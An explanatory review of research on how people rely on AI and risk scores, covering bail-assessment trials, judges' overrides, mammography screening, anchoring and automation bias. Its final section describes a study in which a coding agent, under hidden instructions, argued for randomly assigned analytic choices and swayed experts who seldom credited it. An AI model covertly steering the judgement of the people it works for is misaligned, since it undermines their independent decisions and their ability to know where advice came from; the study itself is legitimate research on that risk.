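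Suppose the 100 cases are X-rays, and ten of the 30 disagreements concern patients with a metal implant. In those ten, the model is right in two and the person in eight. In the other 20 disagreements, the model is right in 18 and the person in two. A rational user would follow the model except when she saw an implant. She would get 18 + 8 = 26 of the disagreements right, along with the 60 cases in which the person and the model were both right.

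| Who makes the final choice | Share of disagreements in which the model's answer wins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the model's answer always stands | 100% | 80% |
| Rational user | 67% | 86% |
| Rational user who must follow the model as often as the person did | 70% | 85.4% |
| The real person | 70% | 79% |

The third row makes it possible to divide the person's loss into two parts. Let R be the rational user's score, R₀ the score of the person or the model alone, whichever is better, and Rₘ the score in the third row. B is the real person's score. Then

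reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀).

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, reliance loss is 0.6 / 6 = 0.10 and discrimination loss is 6.4 / 6 = 1.07. Their sum is above 1 because the person did worse than the model alone.

By this standard she over-relies slightly, following the model in 70% of disagreements when 67% would be best. Following it a little less often would raise her accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, far less than she could gain by learning that the model does badly on X-rays with implants. If the cases had been indistinguishable, the best rate would have been 100%, and the same 70% would have been under-reliance. Guo and colleagues' method can also weight errors by seriousness instead of counting them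 equally, so that a missed infection, for example, counts nine times as much as a needless treatment.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and reached different explanations for some of the results. In one of them, a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had made people over-rely on it. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than a rational user would, but that nearly all of their shortfall in performance compared with such a user came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

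In another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even a rational user would have gained little from the people's answers. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing complementarity, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the model's prediction, as in the standard two-step experiment, had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The two-step design may therefore make people look better at deciding how much to rely on a model than they would be at work.

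With this method, it is hard to work out what a rational user could know. Every hotel review is different, so the data can't show how often the model is right about reviews exactly like any given review. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the observed results as the true probabilities, which in effect gives the rational user hindsight when every case is unique. In the X-ray example, this would raise the rational user's score from 86% to 90%, and the real person would again be penalized for mistakes that nobody could have avoided. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which avoids this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

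Guo and colleagues' method also requires a choice between two answers, so it can't be applied to a radiologist who raises her risk estimate from 40% to 50% after seeing a model's estimate of 30%. It also can't show whether someone with a high discrimination loss has misjudged the model or herself. Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance ignores whether people reject wrong advice. This is true of the reliance rate alone, but following wrong advice despite having good reason to reject it increases a person's discrimination loss.

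### Did participants have enough information?

A researcher can call a decision a mistake only if the participant could have worked out a better one. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) reviewed 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best response, and three of the ten did so only in some conditions.

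In a simplified version of one example from the literature, participants use a model's predictions of delays to decide whether to book flights. Researchers tell them that the model is right 80% of the time, for both late and punctual flights, and that booking a late flight or passing up a punctual one costs them 50 cents. The researchers don't say what share of flights are late. Suppose the model predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and participants shouldn't book. If only a tenth are late, the chance is 31%, and they should book despite the prediction. Participants who guess differently about the share of late flights will make different choices, and researchers can't call either choice biased.

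The hotel review experiment had a similar weakness. Participants learned roughly how the AI worked and got feedback on two practice reviews, but they weren't told how accurate it was. Someone who reasonably assumed it was usually right would have followed a lot of wrong advice, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which it was wrong half the time.

The way participants are paid can also confuse the results. Only seven of the 39 experiments clearly used the same rule to reward participants as to judge their decisions. If researchers pay a flat fee but count a missed illness as worse than a false alarm, participants may be aiming for something other than the best score under that rule.

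Doctors and judges rarely have complete information, so there is a case for studying how people decide without it. Hullman and colleagues accept that experiments that give participants incomplete information can describe behaviour. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, they can also show whether the model makes decisions more accurate. But they can't conclude that people are bad at using the model, because a participant's wrong guess about how the experiment works would look the same as bias.

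### Trust and reliance

Asking people how much they trust a model is easier than running these experiments, and researchers often do both. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review also collected ratings such as trust, confidence or mental effort. They warn that researchers still confuse trust with reliance, and reliance with appropriate reliance. A person can give high ratings to a system that agrees with her, whether or not it is accurate. Campagner and colleagues object when researchers count how often people switch to the model's answer and call the result trust. A person can believe that a model is right in one case without trusting it in general.

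Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how much they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, relative AI reliance was 0.30 without explanations and 0.39 with them, while average trust was almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to consulting the experts.

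The rate of agreement between people and AI is also a poor substitute for a measure of over-reliance. Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians who used AI to help interpret MRI scans, X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. Clinicians and AI agreed in as many as 81% of decisions. But on the MRI scans, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer despite correct advice from the AI were almost seven times the odds of switching to the correct answer.

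## Do people who are shown risk scores decide better in practice?

In most laboratory experiments on risk scores, participants' answers don't affect real patients or defendants. Working judges and doctors know more about each case than those participants do, and they have something to lose if a decision goes badly. Researchers have therefore studied real decisions too, and the most reliable way is to randomize who sees the score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, lists a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first field trial to do this with judges.

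### The Dane County trial

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, as Imai and colleagues describe. If the number was even, they gave the judge a printout of the PSA scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. If it was odd, the judge decided without the printout. (The officials who hold these hearings are court commissioners, but most papers on the trial call them judges.)

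The main analysis, which Ben-Michael and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2025, covers 1,891 first arrests. It reduces each decision to a choice between a signature bond and cash bail of any amount. The researchers could work out the PSA's recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives these counts:

| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
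|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and in 75.5% when they did. The rise of about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. Judges who saw the PSA printout still gave a signature bond to nearly half of the people for whom it recommended cash bail. The printout changed who got cash bail more than it changed the share of people who got it, which was 25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it.

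### Comparing errors that nobody can see

More agreement with the recommendation is an improvement only if judges moved towards it in the right cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as an error to give a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or to give cash bail to someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Researchers can identify every error of the first kind from court records, but not errors of the second kind, because nobody observes whether a defendant given cash bail would have been arrested again on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

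Randomization gets around this. Since chance decided which cases came with a printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, and then appears in the records as released with no new arrest, or gets needless cash bail. So if one group has 20 more people who were released and had no new arrest, it must have 20 fewer who got needless cash bail. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

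| Per 1,000 defendants | Without scores | With scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 580 | +20 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Needless cash bail, if 800 would stay out of trouble | 240 | 220 | −20 |
| Needless cash bail, if 700 would stay out of trouble | 140 | 120 | −20 |

Nobody knows whether the true number is 700 or 800, but the change is the same either way. The scores prevent 20 mistaken signature bonds and 20 needless cash bails, or 40 errors per 1,000 defendants. In general,

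change in error rate = change in share released with a new arrest − change in share released with no new arrest.

Both terms on the right are in the records. If needless cash bail and a mistaken release are not equally serious, an analyst can multiply the last term by its relative seriousness.

The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the bail decision, but this could be wrong. Lawyers on both sides also saw the PSA in the even-numbered cases, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report. A defence lawyer could have told a client about a bad score. The printout may also have changed the conditions judges set, such as regular check-ins, which the analysis leaves out. Separately, the same judges handled cases with and without printouts. If they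 learned from the printouts which parts of a criminal record matter, and applied this in cases without a printout, the trial would underestimate the effect of the scores.

### What the trial found

Showing judges the printout did not significantly change how often they mistakenly gave signature bonds or needlessly required cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates of these effects as relatively precise. They also found no sign that judges overrode the recommendation in the right cases.

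Nobody in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for the error rate it would have had without a judge. Following every PSA recommendation would have meant cash bail for about 36% of defendants instead of 25%, and significantly more needless cash bail. When the outcome was a missed hearing or a new violent arrest, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judges'. For new arrests of any kind, the comparison depends on how bad needless cash bail is relative to a mistaken release. Across ratios from 0.01 to 100, judges were clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, and neither was clearly better below that. Dane County's rule for turning scores into recommendations may be partly responsible, since a more lenient rule would have produced less needless bail from the same scores.

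Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judges and would have imposed more needless cash bail. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do. But a better model given the same short list of facts would still lack the police officer's account of the arrest, which the judge had.

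The *PNAS* analysis used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases and presents its results as an illustration of its method. The final report, by Griffin and colleagues, came out earlier but covers the whole trial, and its results are similar. Decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations when the PSA was available. For example, among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% got a signature bond with the PSA and 58% without it. New arrests barely differed, at 28% of defendants with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The report also found no significant effect on violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities.

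Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't separate people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. The other is that cash bail did little to change behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that held among people with a score of 5, moving 13 in every 100 of them from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent less than one new arrest, an effect too small for a trial of this size to detect, however good the score.

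These results also come from a single county in Wisconsin, a state with no commercial bail bondsmen. Defendants there have to raise the full bail amount, while in many other states a bondsman will post it for a fee.

### A second trial, in Utah

A trial in four Utah counties, part of the same series of experiments, suggests that the effect of a score depends on how judges decide without it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. Utah judges made bail decisions from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA recommended. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the scores and 46.1% with them. The share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18% to about 24%, whereas in Dane County it had hardly changed.

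Whether that was an improvement depends on how much good and harm cash bail does. A risk score doesn't distinguish between two people who would both be arrested again after release, even if bail would prevent only one of the arrests. Imai and colleagues therefore calculated the value of the decisions under many assumptions about how harmful bail is, how harmful a new arrest is, and how much a judge should regret bail that turned out to be needless. When they assumed that cash bail was more harmful, decisions made with the PSA were better under a wider range of the other assumptions. Someone who thinks cash bail does little harm could see no clear benefit in the same data.

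These calculations rely on randomization, but they also assume that the researchers had all the information that influenced the judges. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers obtained the files, including the police officers' statements, and there was no hearing where a judge could notice anything else.

### Courts that adopted scores without a trial

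Most evidence from courts compares decisions before and after they adopted a risk tool, and some of it looks far more encouraging. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research*, a list of studies of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), describes one comparison in which the release rate rose from 53% to 73% with no significant change in court attendance or public safety. The organisation concludes that most such studies find more releases, without an increase in missed hearings or arrests, when courts use the PSA "combined with other pretrial improvements".

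Those other changes make the results hard to interpret. New Jersey introduced the PSA in 2017 as part of a reform that nearly eliminated money bail and led police to issue more summonses in place of arrests. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, release conditions changed most at a hearing held before anyone had completed the PSA. The researchers there suggest that the tool started a wider change in attitudes. That may be true, but the score itself can't have informed those decisions. Before-and-after studies show that courts can release more people without an obvious rise in crime, but they don't show that scores help judges choose whom to release.

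An early effect can also fade, as it did in Kentucky. The state made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied what followed. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways". She also found that the total number of people released rose only slightly, and that missed hearings and new arrests increased.

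Some of these tools' influence may come from the recommendation rather than the information in the score. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases but not others. For defendants near the borderline, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright thinks recommendations change the downside of certain decisions for the judge, as McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest. That would explain how a tool can change decisions without helping judges tell which defendants are riskier.

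Virginia gave judges risk scores to use in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores, but that public safety and the incarceration rate did not detectably improve. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other goals. The main example, from Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, is the treatment of young people. They get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges were often lenient with them, in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

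A judge who is lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores may understand the scores perfectly well but think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old. Her leniency still limits what the tool can achieve, because age is one of the score's most important inputs. A state that wants to use such scores to reduce reoffending would first have to decide whether it is willing to punish people more severely for being young.

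### Who should override a score?

Bail is a better setting than sentencing for testing whether judges err when they override a risk tool, because the law often gives them a narrower goal in bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The city uses its own risk tool, not the PSA. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges there jailed 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

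A judge might override the tool just because she is more lenient than the people who set its threshold, which isn't a prediction error. To remove that difference, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. The researchers compare this with the estimated rate if the court had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the tool's rate is 17.5%, so the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

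Some of those 80 people were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. As in New York, the courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random. This let the researchers take everyone below a given score, see how the misconduct rate changed as judges released a larger share of them, and extend that trend to a judge who released them all. The answer depends on extending the trend correctly, but several ways of doing so gave similar results. Without this step, the data could show only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

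On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had made the decisions at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than chance at choosing when to override it. The other 10% did better than the tool. They were no more experienced than the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar records, so the difference in their performance seems to come from private information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a weaker judge heard the case of a defendant arrested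 for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate for other people fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such drop.

This result can be consistent with the one from Dane County, where following the score alone would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judges. The two studies test different things. Angelova and colleagues test whether the judge or the tool ranks people better by risk when the number released is held fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendations actually made in Dane County, which called for much more cash bail than the judges did. A score can rank people better than most judges even if the rule that turns it into a recommendation is too harsh. The tools also differed, and the city in Angelova and colleagues' study had updated its own several times using local cases.

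The study of overrides also has no group of judges who worked without the tool, so it can't show whether the judges who used it would have done just as well without it. It does show that most of them would have made fewer errors by following the tool more closely.

### Catching a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They see a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records about the family. For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of the inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop Decisions in the Presence of Erroneous Algorithmic Scores* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared those scores with the ones the software should have produced. Workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the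 tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

The workers had heard the caller's allegations, which the fault didn't affect, so they could notice a mismatch if a family's history was alarming and the score was 3. This is good evidence that people can guard against corrupted data, but weaker evidence that they catch a model's ordinary errors, because when the inputs are right and only the prediction is wrong, nothing on the screen may look odd. The study also compared decisions with the corrected score rather than with what later happened to the child, so it can't show that every override was right.

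### A medical trial that succeeded

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The largest screening trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Under standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The radiologists could also see the software's findings while reading.

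Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and false alarms did not rise significantly, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The difference in cancers found was less certain in an earlier interim analysis of 80,033 women, where the rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it (p = 0.052).

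Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. A later analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include those that the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI was no worse on this measure, which was all the trial was designed to show. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. Most of the extra cancers detected were small and early-stage, which the panel reasonably takes as a sign of real benefit. But some small tumours grow slowly, and it will take many more years to learn whether fewer women die.

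Most of the reduction in work comes from the rule that sets how many radiologists read each mammogram. If only one radiologist had read each mammogram, the number of readings would have fallen by 50%, so a fall of 44% means that two radiologists read only about one in eight. The hospital gets that reduction even if no radiologist becomes better at using a score, so the accompanying rise in detection is the more remarkable result.

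The rule's main risk is that a cancer will get a low score and be seen by only one reader. The study of different software versions, based on Norwegian screening records, found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 93.5% for a newer version. The newer version would therefore send more of these cancers to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

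### Why scores helped in one place and not in another

The difference between medicine and law doesn't fully explain the contrast, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study got no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's predictions. Breast screening and bail differ in several other ways that probably matter more.

One difference is how accurately the model predicts the outcome. The newer mammography software had an AUROC of 0.928 in the Norwegian data, while outside tests of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gave figures between 0.57 and 0.70. A mammogram, like the clinical data used to predict sepsis, is much more directly related to the outcome than a criminal record is, so radiologists could gain more from the software than judges could from the PSA.

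Whether a risk score improves outcomes also depends on whether the action it informs works. Surgeons can usually remove a tumour that a radiologist finds, but cash bail may do little to change a defendant's behaviour. The Dane County trial could therefore have produced the same null result on arrests and attendance even with a far better score. A better score should still have reduced the classification errors that Ben-Michael and colleagues measured.

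The people using the scores also had different goals. Radiologists look for the same thing the software is designed to detect, while Virginia's judges were weighing blame as well as risk. The Swedish hospitals reorganised the work around the score, whereas Dane County added a sheet of paper showing the score to an otherwise unchanged hearing.

No study separates these explanations, because MASAI and the court trials differ in all of them. Even within MASAI, the gain in detection could have come from the software's marks on the images, from radiologists paying more attention to mammograms with a score of 10, or from both. In another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and mammograms with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that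 this also beat ordinary double reading. So a score can be useful without influencing anyone's first reading, but researchers haven't compared the two arrangements directly.

The most informative experiment that courts have not yet run would pair the risk score with an action known to work, such as court reminders. A court could randomly vary whether staff use a risk score to decide who gets extra help getting to a hearing. If attendance still didn't improve, the likely cause would be the score or how staff used it, rather than bail being ineffective.

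## Why do people follow a model that is wrong, or reject one that is right?

The same people often make both mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories use this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA to test. Direct sequencing requires at least 25%, and a sample below that can give a falsely reassuring result. The participants assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

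Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong ended up right along with it. Participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI only in those 67 cases, and Rosbach and colleagues describe the participants as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was correct. The AI still helped on average, since an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing 25%. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

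### Anchoring and time pressure

One explanation for the harmful changes is anchoring, in which people shift their estimate towards a number they have seen, even if it is wrong. Participants' final estimates were close to a weighted average of their own earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (weight 0.44). Someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically have ended up near 40%.

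If two estimates are equally good and their errors are unrelated, averaging them is the best way to combine them, so giving the AI almost half the weight isn't necessarily a bias. The better evidence for anchoring is that participants also moved towards the AI's estimate, though by less, when it was further from the truth than their own.

The experiment probably overstates the AI's influence, because nobody assessed the images twice without it. A pathologist who estimates 27% today may estimate 23% in two weeks for no particular reason. If the AI had also wrongly put that image below 25%, Rosbach and colleagues would have counted the change as automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. On the other hand, the 7% is a share of all judgements, including those in which the AI was right, so wrong advice must have changed right answers more than 7% of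 the time.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Under the countdown, the weight people gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but the number of right answers that turned wrong was 19 out of 280 with or without it. Those wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases on each side, the difference could easily be chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a long queue of samples. Earlier experiments on time pressure had mixed results, and some found that people rely on automation less when they are rushed.

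The timing of the advice also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before thinking about the case themselves. Physicians did too, especially when they started by reading a language model's explanation.

### Why outcomes don't always correct the mistake

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop following bad advice once they see its results. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked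 equally well in both groups.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, a difference of 50 percentage points. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but to only 56% of the others. By leaving patients untreated, the average physician lost one or two recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients and six or seven among the others. Physicians later rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

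In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. This is what an average physician would have seen:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 23 patients, 16 recovered | 11 patients, 8 recovered |
| Not treated | 7 patients, 5 recovered | 19 patients, 13 recovered |
| Physicians' rating of the drug (correct answer: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

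The recovery rate is about 70% whether or not patients took the drug, and whichever label the AI gave them. But a physician who mainly remembers patients who took the drug and got better will remember 16 labelled highly sensitive and 8 with the other label, which seems to confirm both the drug and the label. She caused that difference by treating more of the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the selective labels problem, past decisions also determine what anyone can learn from the outcomes.

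Some of the physicians' faith in the labels was reasonable. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few, chance could easily create or hide a gap of 25 percentage points in recovery rates, so results from 60 patients couldn't refute a classification that someone had properly tested. Vinas and colleagues didn't say whether anyone had tested this one, but they think participants probably assumed so. That doesn't excuse the ratings in the second experiment, because the 60 patients taken together gave fairly good evidence that the drug's effect was nowhere near 47 or 68 points.

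Distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people from this mistake. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability had a significant effect on how they used the drug. The same research team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in experiments that did not present the labels as an AI's work. The mistake may therefore come from acting on any authoritative label, and AI is a new source of such labels. In clinics, doctors know far more about a patient than a label and an outcome, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their results there.

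### Checking takes effort

Anchoring and faulty learning are biases, but following a model without checking it can also be a deliberate way to save effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran five studies in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often people accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to check, and how much money a correct answer earned. The effect of money suggests that over-reliance is not simply a fixed flaw in human thinking.

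The choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Checking is worth the effort when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × loss from the mistake > cost of checking.

Suppose checking a model's estimate takes a doctor 3 units of effort and reveals 80% of errors, and she considers each missed error as bad as 50 units of effort. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases, a check saves her 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8 units on average, more than the effort it takes, so she checks every case. Among 1,000 cases there are 200 errors, and 40 get through. The hospital then buys a better model that is wrong in 5% of cases. A check now saves her 2 units on average, less than the effort it takes, so she stops checking and all 50 errors get through, 10 more than with the worse model.

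Stopping the checks is sensible from the doctor's point of view, because it saves her 3,000 units of effort. But if each mistake does the patient 500 units of harm, a check was still worth 20 and she should have kept checking. This kind of over-reliance comes from the gap between the harm a mistake does to the person who decides and the harm it does to everyone else. Blame and liability can narrow or distort that gap.

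This account fits the maze studies well but doesn't explain every case. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw each patient's outcome without having to ask for it. But they still had to track recovery rates in four groups, which takes effort, so the two explanations are hard to separate even there.

A person who is unsure can also suspend judgement instead of accepting or rejecting the advice. In a hospital, that might mean ordering a test or asking a colleague. A precise answer on a screen can make this seem unnecessary. Suppose a doctor working alone would settle 80 of 100 cases and send the other 20 for a test. If a model answers all 100 and she accepts its answers in those 20, she hasn't abandoned any right answers, but a test might have prevented any errors among them. The physicians and pathologists in the experiments above had to answer every time, so their results don't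 include this harm.

### An agent with a random preference

In all of these examples, somebody knows or could find out the right answer, but much expert work involves choosing between defensible options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) notes that people usually assume experts still make these choices themselves when they hand the rest of the work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. The company tested that assumption with its own coding agent, Claude Code.

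*Who's Aligned to Whom?* describes the trial in full. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data, and gave each one records from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms that chose to join. Its board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or close it, and had decided it was worth keeping if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%.

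Each analyst faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
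| What to recommend | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

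On the first four decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference for an option made analysts 72 percentage points more likely to choose it. Some analysts may have had no opinion of their own, but even those who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them.

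The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend what the agent favoured (p = 0.069), so the trial doesn't rule out that the agent's preference had no effect. It also didn't clearly show that the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that went against their own estimate; that effect was 23 points (p = 0.110).

The agent may instead have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. For example, measuring yield per hectare may give an effect above the board's threshold, while measuring yield per unit of cost gives one below it. The agent's preferences on the first four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to it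 in advance, so it needs repeating with new analysts.

Afterwards, the analysts could correctly recall most of what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may still have been aware of its influence, since a person who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as her reason without saying where she heard it. But someone reading the explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed.

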